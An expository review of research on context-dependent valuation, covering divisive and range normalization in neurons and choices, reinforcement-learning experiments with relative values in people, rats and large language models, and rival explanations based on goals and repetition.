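The size of the effect depends on how noise changes with the firing rate. In many neurons, the variance of the firing rate grows in proportion to the rate, so dividing all the rates also makes them less variable. The third snack worth $2 would then reduce the ratio of gap to noise by 11% instead of 20%. If the standard deviation grew in proportion to the rate, the third snack would not change the ratio.

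Range normalization predicts the opposite, that a more valuable third snack should make the choice easier. Raising the third snack's value from $0 to $2 shrinks the range of values from $4 to $2, so the $1 gap between the good snacks grows from a quarter of the range to half. Because the predictions differ, experimenters can test the rules using behaviour alone.

### Monkeys and snacks

Louie, Khaw and Glimcher (2013), in *Normalization is a general neural mechanism for context-dependent decision making*, tested the prediction in monkeys choosing among rewards of different sizes and in people choosing among snacks. Columbia University's lecture slides *Reference Dependence* describe the human experiment. Forty people first bid on each of 30 snacks, under rules that made honest bidding the best strategy. They then chose from sets of three snacks, each with two valuable ones and a less valuable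 distractor. The researchers used the bids to determine which choice was correct. In both species, choices between the best two options became less accurate as the distractor gained value.

Webb and colleagues later refitted the snack data with several models. One was multinomial probit, in which the random variation in value can differ between options and be correlated across them. This model can produce many violations of independence of irrelevant alternatives without normalization. Divisive normalization reproduced the pattern in the choices, but neither multinomial probit nor range normalization did.

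They also ran a new experiment with different people, varying the number of options. In the largest sets, the chance of picking the best snack fell by up to 20%. The divisive model, with constants estimated from the 2013 data, predicted these choices better than a standard probit model or a range model, even though both of those were fitted to the new choices. More options could also lower accuracy for other reasons, such as people not looking at every item, but those reasons less easily explain why constants from the earlier experiment would predict the size of the drop.

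Quanta Magazine's *The Neuroscience Behind Bad Decisions* (2016) reported that Glimcher had shown the theory to work under specific conditions, such as those of the snack experiment, and that he hoped for "a grand unified theory of choice".

### A failed replication

In *Value-based attention but not divisive normalization influences decisions with multiple alternatives*, Gluth, Kern and colleagues (2020) repeated the snack experiment and ran a second one that tracked eye movements, registering the plans for both in advance. The distractor's value did not change the accuracy of choices between the best two snacks in either experiment. The researchers also found no effect in comparable data from another laboratory, and identified a weakness in one of the original analyses that may have made a positive result more likely.

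Valuable distractors still drew more looks and slowed people's decisions. Gluth and colleagues propose that a valuable item attracts attention, and that people gather evidence in favour of whatever they are looking at. An earlier paper from Gluth's group, *Value-based attentional capture affects multi-alternative decision making*, found that an option's value affected whether people looked at it first, even after accounting for their eventual choice. This addresses the possibility that people simply look at what they already intend to choose. If attention works as Gluth and colleagues propose, a distractor can slow a decision without making it less accurate, which is what the snack experiments found.

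Webb, Glimcher and Louie replied that divisive normalization does influence such decisions, and the debate turned to how to estimate ω. The theory requires ω to be zero or positive. A negative ω would mean that a more valuable distractor makes the choice between the other two options easier. If a fitting procedure rules out negative values for every person, some estimates will be positive by chance and none will be negative, so the average will be positive even if the distractor has no effect. Gluth's team therefore estimated ω both with and without the restriction. When they allowed negative values, very few people in the eye-tracking experiment had a positive ω.

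The failed replication copied the original design, so it weakens the snack result considerably. It matters less for the parietal recordings, because a neuron could divide by the sum of the values while a later stage corrects for the division, as the orbitofrontal circuit seems to do for range adaptation.

### Hiring and elections

Chang, Gershman and Cikara, in *Comparing Value Coding Models of Context-dependence in Social Choice*, used the design with job candidates instead of snacks. Participants rated photographs of 30 candidates by how likely they would be to hire each one, then chose among three candidates in 250 trials. In the first version, with 36 participants, people chose the highest-rated candidate 74.2% of the time, the second-highest 24.5% and the distractor 1.4%. The divisive model described these choices better than models that used untransformed or range-normalized ratings.

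Once the model accounted for the normalized gap between the top two candidates, a more highly rated distractor made people more likely to hire the best one, which seemed to be the opposite of the expected effect. The result held in a second version, in which each candidate first appeared alone for a second so that participants paid attention to all of them. It did not hold in a third version with 53 people, but a fourth with 150 again favoured the divisive model.

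Chang and colleagues read the distractor's effect as the opposite of what divisive normalization predicts, but the model's own figures make this less clear. The model divides the gap between the top two candidates by the sum of the ratings, so a higher-rated distractor already shrinks the gap, and the separate distractor term measures only the rest of its effect. If the top two are rated 80 and 70 out of 100, and the distractor's rating rises from 20 to 40, the coefficients from the first version give two opposing effects. The smaller gap lowers the log-odds of hiring the best candidate by 0.08, and the distractor term raises them by 0.07. These nearly cancel, so the fitted model predicts almost no distractor effect for such candidates. When the top two are further apart, it predicts that a higher-rated distractor reduces accuracy.

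The same researchers then examined three-way elections to the US Congress, using ratings of how competent the candidates appeared. The results were consistent with divisive normalization. But an election adds up the choices of many voters. A strong third candidate may take votes mostly from one of the other two, as the similar candidate did in Sripada's hiring example, and so change the ratio of their votes even if no voter's brain divides each value by a sum.

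### Distractors that help

In other experiments, participants saw two gambles they could choose, each with its own prize and probability of winning, and a third marked as unavailable. In 2014 Bolton Chau and colleagues reported that people chose less accurately when the unavailable gamble was poor than when it was good. One proposed explanation is that a good unavailable gamble slows the decision, which leaves more time to compare the other two.

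*Clarifying the role of an unavailable distractor in human multiattribute choice* re-examined data from 144 people in five such datasets and traced this benefit to the selection of trials. Experimenters had measured difficulty by the difference in expected value, which is prize multiplied by probability. But many people seem to compare gambles by adding prize and probability, which makes some pairs easier than their expected values suggest. A 90% chance of £1 beats an 80% chance of £1 by 0.1 under either method. A 50% chance of £0.50 beats a 30% chance of £0.50 by 0.1 in expected value, but by 0.2 under addition. Good distractors will appear to help if they happen to accompany pairs like the second.

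As a control, participants also saw the same pairs without a distractor. The researchers matched each of these trials to the distractor that had accompanied the pair elsewhere. Accuracy rose with the value of the absent distractor as much as it had with the value of the real one, so the apparent benefit came from the pairs. When the researchers measured value by addition, a modest effect in the opposite direction remained, with better distractors reducing accuracy. Divisive normalization predicts this, but a different model, in which people distort the comparison of prizes and of probabilities separately, also reproduced it.

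Other researchers think distractors both help and harm. *Consistent patterns of distractor effects during decision making* reports data from three sites in which valuable distractors helped when the available gambles were close in value and tended to harm when the gambles were far apart. This pattern comes from the same kind of trials, so the problem with matched pairs applies here too.

A later analysis in *eLife* starts from the finding that the distractor had no effect on average in the same 144 people, and tests whether its effect differed between them. It estimated how far each person multiplied prize and probability and how far they added them. Better distractors improved accuracy among the 71 people who leaned most towards multiplying and reduced it among the other 73. The difference between the groups survived several changes to the analysis, but the reduction in accuracy was only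 just statistically significant and disappeared in one of the variants.

Brain stimulation gives more direct evidence that the parietal cortex is involved. In *Intraparietal stimulation disrupts negative distractor effects in human multi-alternative decision-making*, researchers used magnetic pulses to disrupt part of the human intraparietal cortex, which weakened the harmful effect of valuable distractors and strengthened the helpful one. This agrees with the recordings in monkeys and would be hard to explain if the harmful effect were only an artifact of the trials. It does not identify the computation behind the effect, because the intraparietal cortex also helps direct attention.

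Another difference between the tasks is that people could choose the distractor in the snack and hiring experiments but not in the gambling experiments. If normalization requires a meaningful alternative, as the forced trials of Yamada and colleagues suggest, an option marked as unavailable might add little to the sum.

### Errors as the price of precision

Glimcher argues that errors of this kind are part of an efficient design. Economists have usually assumed that a chooser can represent the value of every option exactly and without using any resources. But a brain has to use neurons and energy to reduce the noise in its signals. Each further reduction prevents fewer errors than the last, so at some point the next one would use more resources than preventing those errors is worth. An animal at that point still makes mistakes, but would be worse off with a brain that made fewer. Webb and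 colleagues add that when neurons are noisy and their firing has an upper limit, divisive normalization produces the fewest errors possible.

Adding neurons has diminishing returns in the snack example. Averaging over independent neurons divides the standard deviation of the noise by the square root of their number, so halving it takes four times as many neurons. With the third snack worth $2, quadrupling the neurons cuts errors from 24% to 8%. Each error costs the shopper $1, so the average loss per choice falls from 24 cents to 8. Quadrupling the neurons again would save less than another 8 cents. Averaging also cannot remove noise that the neurons share.

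Whether the saving justifies the extra neurons depends on the resources they require, which Glimcher does not estimate. Glimcher says that the resources needed for further precision "might" outweigh the benefit. The energy used in a single decision is trivial. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so a 200-kilocalorie snack could power all of it for more than 11 hours. The argument works only if it weighs the resources needed to grow the extra neurons and keep them alive for a lifetime against the benefit to all the choices they would improve. Glimcher does write about evolutionary timescales, but on those scales the benefits are as hard to measure as the resources used. A chooser can also become more precise by gathering evidence for longer, and the people in the experiments by Gluth and colleagues did take longer when the distractor was valuable.

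Theorists often measure the cost in units of information instead of energy. Bhui, Lai and Gershman review this approach in *Resource-rational decision making*. It treats decisions as optimal under limited cognitive resources and has been applied to random choice, reference points and the tendency to repeat past actions. Webb and colleagues cite a derivation of divisive normalization from a trade-off between the cost of errors and the cost of reducing randomness. Such a derivation shows that the rule is optimal under some cost function. To show that the brain is efficient, researchers would also have to measure the cost independently of the choices it is meant to explain.

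The best rule also depends on what we assume about neurons and their environment. Rustichini and colleagues assumed that firing rises linearly with value, and found that full range adaptation was best for choosing between juices. In vision, divisive normalization is efficient partly because it removes statistical dependencies between parts of natural images. Values might depend on each other in a similar way if good options tend to occur together, as they do on an expensive restaurant's menu. To argue that dividing by the alternatives on offer is efficient, we would need evidence of how often real choices have this structure.

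There is better evidence that adapting to past rewards improves choice. In *Multiple timescales of normalized value coding underlie adaptive choice behavior*, monkeys faced the same test choices between two juices, mixed in with other trials whose rewards varied either a little or a lot around the same average. Both monkeys made the test choices more consistently when the other rewards varied less, and their exchange rates between the juices did not detectably change. This confirms the benefit that efficient coding predicts, but the experiment varied past rewards rather than adding a third option on the screen. It also did not measure the downsides of greater precision.

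Glimcher hopes to explain systematic inconsistencies as well as random ones. For example, someone might choose a certain $3 over a 50% chance of $10 when a 50% chance of $3 is also on offer, but choose the 50% chance of $10 when that third option is removed. Dividing by the sum cannot produce this reversal by itself, because it leaves the options in the same order. Webb and colleagues acknowledge this limit and point to an extension that normalizes separate features, such as price and quality, before combining them into a value.

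## Learners who prefer 7.5 cents to 25 cents: values learned relative to their context

Rescaling values during learning can change how the options rank, unlike dividing by the sum at the moment of choice. A learner who remembers only how good each option was compared with its usual alternative may later choose the less valuable of two options from different settings.

### Four pairs of symbols

Bavard, Lebreton and colleagues tested this with 60 people in *Reference-point centering and range-adaptation enhance human reinforcement learning* (2018). On each trial, participants chose between two abstract symbols, which came in four fixed pairs. One pair could win them 1 euro, another could win them 10 cents, and the other two could lose them 1 euro or 10 cents. In each pair, one symbol produced the gain or loss 75% of the time and the other 25% of the time, and otherwise nothing happened. Participants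 saw each pair 20 times, in mixed order, and had to learn from the outcomes which symbol was better.

Participants completed two sessions, each with new symbols, and then took an unexpected transfer test. The test showed the eight symbols from the second session in every possible combination, without feedback.

The better symbol of the small-gain pair was worth 7.5 cents per choice (75% of 10 cents), and the worse symbol of the large-gain pair was worth 25 cents (25% of 1 euro). Participants chose the 7.5-cent symbol on 71% of the trials in which it appeared, but the 25-cent symbol on only 41%. These rates come from comparisons with all seven other symbols, but participants also preferred the 7.5-cent symbol when choosing directly between the two.

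In the transfer test, participants chose the better symbol of the small-loss pair, which lost 2.5 cents per choice on average, more often than the worse symbol of the small-gain pair, which gained 2.5 cents. The rates were 0.56 and 0.42. No money depended on this test, which may have made people less careful, but carelessness alone would push both rates towards one half without reversing their order.

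### How relative coding reverses the order

Bavard and colleagues wrote a formula for a learner that codes every outcome relative to its pair:

relative reward = outcome ÷ |V| + (1 if V is negative, otherwise 0)

V is the first nonzero outcome the learner sees in that pair, and |V| is its absolute value. V is 1 euro in the large-gain pair and 10 cents in the small-gain pair, so in both pairs a win counts as 1 and winning nothing counts as 0. In the loss pairs, a loss counts as −1 + 1 = 0, and avoiding a loss counts as 1. Dividing by |V| removes the difference in size between euros and cents, and adding 1 in the loss pairs makes an avoided loss as good as a gain. The better symbol therefore averages 0.75 in every pair, and the worse one averages 0.25.

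The model that best described people's choices was a hybrid:

hybrid reward = ω × relative reward + (1 − ω) × absolute reward

The absolute reward is the outcome in euros. The weight ω ranges from 0 for a fully absolute learner to 1 for a fully relative one, and averaged 0.50 across the 60 participants. The table shows each symbol's average value under the three codes.

| Symbol | Absolute | Relative | Hybrid (ω = 0.5) |
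|---|---|---|---|
| Large gain, better | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Large gain, worse | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Small gain, better | 0.075 | 0.75 | 0.41 |
| Small gain, worse | 0.025 | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| Small loss, better | −0.025 | 0.75 | 0.36 |
| Small loss, worse | −0.075 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Large loss, better | −0.25 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Large loss, worse | −0.75 | 0.25 | −0.25 |

The hybrid learner values the 7.5-cent symbol at 0.41 and the 25-cent symbol at 0.25, so it prefers the wrong one. This happens at any ω above 0.26. The preference between a small loss and a small gain reverses at an ω of only 0.09.

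In exchange, the learner chooses better within the pairs it was trained on. In these models, the chance of choosing the better of two symbols is 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−gap/β)), where the gap is the difference between their values and β sets how random the choices are. With β at 0.15, its average in the hybrid fit, a learner that has fully learned the values would choose as follows.

| Code | Better symbol, large-gain pair | Better symbol, small-gain pair | 7.5-cent symbol over the 25-cent one |
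|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute | 97% | 58% | 24% |
| Hybrid (ω = 0.5) | 97% | 86% | 75% |
| Relative | 97% | 97% | 97% |

An absolute learner barely distinguishes the two small-gain symbols, because 5 cents is small next to the randomness. Rescaling solves that problem but also erases the information that the other pair paid ten times as much. Real participants did choose less accurately when only 10 cents was at stake, by about 10 percentage points in the first of two experiments and 5 in the second.

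The hybrid formula is a composite reward, and as with any composite reward, its weights depend on the units of the signals it combines. An ω of 0.5 looks like an even split only because the largest outcome is 1 euro. If the absolute reward were measured in cents, the same mixture would need an ω of 0.99.

Bavard and colleagues compared the hybrid with four other models, including the purely absolute and purely relative learners. The third model learned absolute values and normalized them only at the moment of choice. It could even out performance between large and small pairs, but it could not produce the reversals in the transfer test because its stored values were still in the right order. The fourth shrank every 1-euro outcome by a constant factor, as if larger sums mattered proportionally less. It described the learning sessions as well as the hybrid did, and it fitted slightly better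 overall among the 20 people in the first experiment. But shrinking a gain cannot make it worth less than a loss, so this model cannot produce the reversal between losing and winning symbols. The evidence for the hybrid therefore comes mainly from the transfer test and from the 40 people in the second experiment.

A good fit does not establish the mechanism, either. Molinaro and Collins (2023) reanalyzed data of this kind in *Intrinsic rewards explain context-sensitive valuation in reinforcement learning* and found that a model based on intrinsic rewards fit almost as many participants as range adaptation did.

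### Easier learning, worse transfer

People's values became more relative as they learned. In the first half of a learning session, the absolute model predicted their choices better, and in the second half the relative model did. Values were also more relative when people got more feedback. In the first experiment of 2018, participants saw only the outcome of the symbol they chose, and ω averaged 0.34. In the second, they also saw the outcome of the other symbol on half of the trials, and ω averaged 0.58. The two experiments used different groups of people, so this comparison is less secure than one within the same group.

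Between the learning and transfer phases, the researchers tested participants' understanding of the task by asking whether the symbols came in fixed pairs and how many pairs there were. Those who answered both questions correctly also had a higher ω than those who got both wrong. Bavard and colleagues conclude that people actively build a picture of each context. Passive habituation is a poor explanation because the pairs alternated too quickly for anyone to get used to one.

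Participants with a higher ω chose better in the 10-cent pairs and worse in the transfer test. Differences in ω accounted for 19% of the variation between people in the 10-cent pairs and 42% in the transfer test. Because the researchers estimated ω from choices in the same experiment, these figures partly reflect how well the model fits.

*The construction and deconstruction of sub-optimal preferences through range-adapting reinforcement learning* (Bavard, Rustichini and Palminteri, 2020) derives a prediction from efficient coding. If range adaptation serves to separate signal from noise, learners should adapt more when outcomes are less uncertain, and therefore make more errors when options appear outside their original context. A learner has to find out what a pair of options offers before it can rescale their values, and an easier task makes that quicker. The prediction is counterintuitive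 because a noisy task seems to need adaptation more.

The three researchers' 2021 experiments confirmed the prediction. As Hayes, Yax and Palminteri (2024) summarize the results in *Large Language Models are Biased Reinforcement Learners*, whatever makes learning easier tends to increase relative coding, which improves choices in the original contexts and harms them in new ones. The order of the training trials also matters. High accuracy in training is therefore no evidence that a learner's values will lead to good choices in new contexts, and under these conditions it can be a sign that they won't.

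### Adjusting the code to the task

Relative values were good enough for everything the participants in the 2018 study knew they had to do. *Human value learning and representation reflects rational adaptation to task demands* (Juechems, Altun and colleagues, 2022) examined whether people learn differently when they expect to compare options across pairs.

Participants advised a manufacturer of replica cars and antiques. They sampled sale prices for six items in three fixed pairs, then recommended which items to make. One group chose only within the original pairs, while the other also chose between items from different pairs. Both groups then learned the prices of six new items in fixed pairs, made another round of recommendations, and took two surprise tests. In one test they chose between the new items in every possible pairing, and in the other they estimated each item's price.

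The new items were designed to mislead relative learners. An item with an average price of 280 was the better of its pair, while items averaging 300 and 320 were the worse of theirs. The group that had seen only fixed pairs preferred the 280 item to both of the others. The group that had seen mixed pairs slightly preferred the more valuable items and made better choices across all the combinations. Its price estimates also followed an absolute scale more closely.

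This first experiment had only 46 participants after exclusions, and they could sample as many prices as they liked, so the second group might have learned more because it sampled more. A second experiment ruled this out by fixing the number of outcomes everyone saw. Juechems and colleagues registered its design in advance and ran it online with 224 people. The results were in the same direction, though the difference in overall accuracy was less than half as large, at 0.31 standard deviations compared with 0.77.

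Many people who had seen only fixed pairs still learned something close to absolute values, which also work for choosing within pairs, and some people in the other group kept to relative values. Juechems and colleagues suggest that the divisive rule from the snack experiments could produce this variety if the learner adjusts the weight on the sum to suit the choices it expects to face. The researchers designed the items to distinguish absolute values from relative ones, but the results cannot show which relative formula people use.

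The two groups had different expectations before they learned the new prices. Someone who learns only afterwards that they need to compare options from different pairs may no longer have the information to do so.

### Rats and people

Rats make the same kind of error. In *Reference Point-Dependent Reinforcement Learning in Humans and Rats*, Ferguson, Soukupova and colleagues (2026) gave both species closely matched tasks with visual patterns. The rewards, food for the rats and points convertible into money for the people, were always the same size and differed only in how often they came. Pattern A was rewarded more often than B in a rich pair, and C more often than D in a poor pair. In a later phase, B and C appeared together.

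*Humans and Rats*, a summary from Bordeaux Neurocampus, where part of the team works, reports that the model that best explained both species' choices measures each outcome against the average reward in its context. Suppose option A gives a reward every time, B 62.5% of the time, C 37.5% of the time and D never. The rich pair, A and B, averages 81.25%, so B falls 18.75 points below its pair's average. The poor pair, C and D, averages 18.75%, so C is 18.75 points above its pair's average. C therefore looks better than B, although it gives a reward less often.

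The preprint's *Supplemental Tables* list how often each species, under three sets of reward rates, chose B over C at the start of the later phase. They also cover a follow-up in which people learned the way the rats had, mostly by seeing one pattern at a time.

| Reward rates for A, B, C, D | People, first trial | Rats, first session | People trained like rats, first trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100%, 50%, 50%, 0% | 17% | 30% | 24% |
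| 100%, 62.5%, 37.5%, 0% | 27% | 33% | 51% |
| 87.5%, 50%, 50%, 12.5% | 30% | 36% | 40% |

Preferring C reduced reward only in the middle row, since B and C were rewarded equally often in the other two. The follow-up makes the middle row harder to interpret, because people trained the way the rats had been no longer preferred C, although the rats did. Boredom is one possible reason, since participants complained that the learning phase was long and dull, but for this set of reward rates their learning was not significantly less accurate than before. They were still biased in a sense, because an unbiased chooser would have favoured B.

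In the later phase, people and rats could see the outcomes of their choices, so they had a chance to correct themselves. In the middle condition, people chose B 27% of the time at the start and 46% of the time over all trials, and the rats improved more slowly. In the first condition, the rats' preference for C did not change across sessions.

The context also affected what people remembered. B had paid off 25 percentage points more often than C. When asked afterwards how often each pattern had paid off, participants in the middle condition underrated B relative to C by 27 points, so they recalled the two as about equal, even after the extra feedback.

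The experiments show that rats shift their reference point, but they don't test whether rats also scale down the value of large rewards to match that of small ones, because every reward was the same size.

### Choices by language models

Researchers had also reported relative value biases in birds and insects. Hayes, Yax and Palminteri (2024) looked for them in language models in *Relative Value Biases in Large Language Models*, using text descriptions of eight slot machines. The machines came in four fixed pairs, and their average payouts ranged from $15 to $36 in steps of $3. Each prompt listed the payouts from all earlier rounds. The models' weights did not change during the task, so they could learn only by using that record.

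The team tested four models in December 2023 and January 2024, and two learned the original pairs well enough for further analysis. In new combinations, GPT-4 Turbo tended to pick the better machine of a poor pair over the worse machine of a richer pair, but only when doing so lost it $3 on average. Llama-2-70B showed no clear bias.

Both models became strongly biased when each line of the record also stated how many dollars more or less one machine had paid than the other. Llama-2-70B then chose a machine averaging $33 over one averaging $18 in only 6 of 30 runs. The bias disappeared when the prompt instead told the models to estimate each machine's payout before choosing. The same request reduces the bias in people but does not remove it.

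A person who has stored only relative values has lost the absolute ones. These models still had access to every payout, and their mistakes came from how they used that record. They therefore resemble human learners less closely than their matching choices suggest, which also explains why one extra instruction could correct the mistakes so effectively.

The larger study, *Large Language Models are Biased Reinforcement Learners*, tested versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, Llama-2-70B and Mixtral-8x7B, accessed in March and April 2024, on five tasks. On average across 1,200 runs, explicit comparisons raised accuracy within the trained sets from 74.6% to 81.5% but lowered it from 77.1% to 73.4% in new combinations. The effect varied by model. GPT-4 Turbo was already close to perfect on most of the trained sets and gained nothing there, while Llama-2-70B improved slightly even in new combinations.

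One of the five tasks was the 2018 experiment, with its gains and losses of 1 euro and 10 cents. A perfect chooser would pick the symbol with the higher relative value in 62.5% of the new combinations. When given a plain record of outcomes, the models picked it 64% of the time, which shows no clear bias. This rose to 78% when they were given explicit comparisons. Hayes and colleagues found a significant bias in two of the five tasks with the plain record and in four with the comparisons.

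They also fitted a hybrid model like the one for people. The weight on relative reward averaged 0.13 with the plain record and 0.26 with the comparisons. These weights are not comparable to the human average of 0.50, because this version of the model divides the absolute rewards by the full range seen so far instead of counting them in euros.

All of these models are now several generations old, and the prompts in the main tests told them to answer without explaining their reasoning. The older models estimated the payouts when told to, and a model that reasons before answering may do so without being told. The size of the bias in 2024 is therefore weak evidence about current systems.

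The bias also appeared in Gemma-7B, a model trained only to predict text, not to chat or follow instructions. It chose the machine with the higher relative value 61% of the time with a plain record, close to the ideal 62.5%, and 91% of the time with explicit comparisons. Hayes and colleagues then examined the model's last hidden layer, just before the output. With the plain record, the difference in relative value between the two machines significantly predicted the activity of 3% of the units, and the difference in absolute value predicted that of 19%. With the comparisons, the difference in relative value predicted the activity of 72% of the units, and the difference in absolute value predicted that of 2%.

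## Rival explanations of context-dependent learning: range, sum, goals and repetition

The experiment in which people came to prefer 7.5 cents to 25 cents cannot distinguish range normalization from divisive normalization. When one symbol pays 10 cents and the other pays nothing, the range and the sum are both 10, so both rules rescale the 10 cents to 1. Eight experiments with 500 people, published by Bavard and colleagues in 2023, do distinguish the two rules. Two other research groups have proposed explanations in which people do not rescale outcomes.

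### Varying the range and the number of options separately

In the first experiment, 50 people learned about ten abstract symbols in four fixed sets. Two sets had a narrow range of average payoffs, from 14 to 50 points, and two had a wide range, from 14 to 86. One set of each width had two symbols, and the other had a third symbol with a payoff in between. After each choice, participants saw the payoffs of all the symbols in the set, which varied by a few points around each symbol's average. After seeing each set 45 times, participants took a transfer test that covered every possible pair of symbols.

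Varying the width of the range tests whether people rescale at all, because a learner who stores absolute values will strongly prefer an 86-point symbol to a 50-point one. The experiment can also test which rule people use by varying the number of symbols, since adding a third symbol of intermediate value lowers the value of the best one only under the divisive rule.

| Set | Average payoff | Divisive value | Range value | Range value to the power 2.97 |
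|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow, two symbols | 14 | 0.22 | 0 | 0 |
| | 50 | 0.78 | 1 | 1 |
| Narrow, three symbols | 14 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| | 32 | 0.33 | 0.5 | 0.13 |
| | 50 | 0.52 | 1 | 1 |
| Wide, two symbols | 14 | 0.14 | 0 | 0 |
| | 86 | 0.86 | 1 | 1 |
| Wide, three symbols | 14 | 0.09 | 0 | 0 |
| | 50 | 0.33 | 0.5 | 0.13 |
| | 86 | 0.57 | 1 | 1 |

The results contradicted the divisive rule. In the transfer test, across 150 people in three versions of the experiment, people chose the best symbols from the three-symbol sets slightly more often than those from the two-symbol sets. The range rule doesn't predict that difference either. Bavard and colleagues suggest that a symbol may get extra credit for beating two rivals instead of one.

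The range rule fitted other choices better than absolute values did. People chose a 50-point symbol less often if it had been the middle symbol of its set than if it had been the best. But they chose the 86-point symbols more often than the best symbols of the narrow sets, so their values were not completely relative.

The researchers then fitted each model to the choices people made while learning, and scored how well it predicted their 180 choices in the transfer test. Scores closer to zero are better, and random guessing would score −125. Across the 150 people, the range model averaged −117, the divisive model −143 and the absolute model −275. The range model did best but barely beat guessing, and the other two did worse than guessing. The scores were probably this poor because many participants had learned the sets almost perfectly, which led the models to predict more consistent choices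 than people later made. The models ranked in the same order in three further experiments with another 150 people, in which some sets had their payoffs at the upper end of the scale.

In *eLife*'s published peer review of Bavard and colleagues, one reviewer objected that divisive normalization is mainly a theory of how the brain compares options at the moment of choice. It predicts little when there are only two options, and the transfer test never offered more. People could store range-normalized values while learning and still divide them by a sum when choosing. The reviewer also cited an experiment by Daviet and Webb that favoured the divisive rule. Like Bavard and colleagues' experiment, it added an option between two others, but it described the options to people instead of having them learn by experience. Bavard and colleagues accept that the rule may apply to described options such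 as snacks, so their result rules it out only for values learned from experience.

### Middle options valued close to the worst

The range rule places both middle symbols halfway between the best and the worst, but in the transfer test people chose them only a little more often than the worst symbols. People may have hardly noticed the middle symbols, which they had picked on only about 7% of the learning trials. The researchers therefore added trials that forced people to pick each symbol five times, but this made no detectable difference.

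They then adjusted the formula by raising the range value to a power:

learned value = (range value)^ω

The best-fitting ω averaged 2.97, which reduces a middle symbol's value from 0.5 to 0.13 and leaves 0 and 1 unchanged. This nonlinear rule describes the choices better, improving the average score from −117 to −98, but it doesn't explain why middle outcomes count for so little.

Two more experiments, with 100 people each, suggest a reason. Each used four sets of three symbols. In two of the sets, the best symbol was visible but unavailable on half of the trials in one experiment and three-quarters in the other. While learning these sets, people chose the middle symbol much more often, on 48% and 67% of trials respectively. In the transfer test, they valued these middle symbols far more than those from sets where the best symbol had always been available, even though the payoffs and their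 ranges were the same and participants had seen every payoff in both cases.

A rule that uses only the payoffs in a set cannot produce this difference. To fit it, Bavard and colleagues needed one exponent for payoffs people had obtained and another for payoffs they had only seen. They suggest that people attend more to what they obtain. Using two exponents keeps the range rule but makes learning depend on a person's own choices, a dependence that the other two accounts explain more directly.

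### An internal reward for getting the best outcome

Molinaro and Collins, in *Intrinsic rewards explain context-sensitive valuation in reinforcement learning*, propose that people reward themselves for reaching a goal. In these tasks the goal is to get the best outcome available, and the learner combines two rewards:

learned reward = ω × goal reward + (1 − ω) × outcome

The goal reward is 1 if the symbol gave the best available outcome and 0 otherwise. The outcome is the payoff divided by the same constant throughout the experiment, so context does not change its scale. The constant is chosen to make reaching the goal worth about as much as the largest payoff.

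With ω at 0.5 and points divided by 100, the symbols worth 14, 50 and 86 get learned values of 0.07, 0.25 and 0.93, and those worth 14, 32 and 50 get 0.07, 0.16 and 0.75. Even without an exponent, the formula puts the middle symbols close to the worst, and it gives the 86-point symbol a higher value than the best symbol of the narrower set. Removing the middle symbol would leave the other values the same, so the number of symbols doesn't matter. The formula reproduces most of the pattern that Bavard and colleagues found, but not the slight preference for the best symbols of three-symbol sets.

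The goal account resembles normalization because the goal reward depends on the comparison set, so 50 points earn it in one set and not in another. In the 2018 experiment with gains and losses, the formula is equivalent to the hybrid of relative and absolute reward. The two differ when a set contains more than two possible outcomes, because the goal reward treats all outcomes below the best as equal. The formula combines a bounded term that depends on context with a term that keeps the absolute payoff.

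Molinaro and Collins compared several models on existing data by estimating how likely each was to have generated a person's choices. Across 800 people, the goal model averaged 34% and the range model 19%, and simpler or mixed strategies made up the rest. In a dataset of 75 people, 47 of whom had schizophrenia or a related disorder, the goal model averaged 50% and the range model 39%. For the 60 people in the 2018 experiment, the figures were 45% and 52%. None of these experiments was designed to distinguish between the two models.

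Molinaro and Collins therefore ran an experiment to separate the range and goal explanations, after registering their predictions. Fifty people learned two sets of three symbols, with average payoffs of 14, 50 and 86 in each set. Each full set appeared 20 times. On another 20 trials, the middle symbol of the first set appeared with only the worst symbol, so it was the better choice. The middle symbol of the second set appeared 20 times with only the best symbol, so it was never the right choice. If people rescale by the range of the whole set, they should find the two middle symbols equally attractive. The goal model predicts that they will prefer the middle symbol from the first set, because it was sometimes the best available.

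People preferred that symbol in 76% of direct choices between the two. They also rated its average payoff at 56 points and the other's at 39, although both averaged 50. The goal model now averaged 83%, compared with 9% for the nonlinear range model. A second group of 55 people showed the same pattern.

The range model could still explain the preference if people treated each pair of symbols as a separate context. To discourage this, the researchers ran a third version in which the unavailable symbol and its payoff stayed on the screen, and the preference remained. They also note that people tended to choose the first of the two middle symbols more often while learning, because it was sometimes the best available. If choosing a symbol makes people more likely to choose it again, that alone could produce the preference.

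### A tendency to repeat choices

Wagner, Wolf and Kiebel (2025), in *Action repetition biases choice in context-dependent decision-making*, argue that repetition explains most of these biases. In their model, the learner estimates absolute values from rewards in the ordinary way and also builds up a repetition bias for each option. Whenever the learner makes a choice, the chosen option's bias moves part of the way towards 1, and the biases of the other options in the set move towards 0. The reward has no effect on this bias. The learner's next choice depends on the sum:

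preference = learned value + repetition bias

Suppose someone learning the 2018 task picks the better symbol on 80% of trials in every pair. If the biases change slowly, the better symbols' biases will settle near 0.8 and the worse ones' near 0.2. Adding each symbol's value in euros to its bias gives 0.075 + 0.8 = 0.875 for the 7.5-cent symbol and 0.25 + 0.2 = 0.45 for the 25-cent symbol. The learner prefers the wrong symbol even though both learned values are correct.

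This sum has the same problem with units as a composite reward. If the values were in cents, the totals would be 8.3 and 25.2, and the learner would choose correctly. The model has no adjustable weight to balance the two terms, so the scale of the rewards determines how much repetition matters. Wagner and colleagues raise a similar point about a 2021 study that found a habit model insufficient. In that study, learned values could reach about 7.5, while the habit term could not exceed 1.

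They tested their model on nine new tasks with 351 people and on six published datasets with another 350. The clearest test varied how often people saw each pair of symbols. The symbols in one pair, shown 50 times, paid off 70% and 50% of the time. Those in the other pair, shown 30 times, paid off 70% and 40% of the time. People always saw the outcomes of both symbols. In the transfer test, they chose between the two 70% symbols.

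A model based on relative value predicts that people will prefer the symbol from the second pair, because it beat its alternative by a larger margin. Wagner and colleagues expected the goal model to predict this too. In earlier tasks where both pairs appeared equally often, 73% of 94 people had preferred the 70% symbol from the pair with the larger difference. In the new task, 29% of 49 people did so on their first transfer choice. The other 71% preferred the symbol from the pair they had seen more often.

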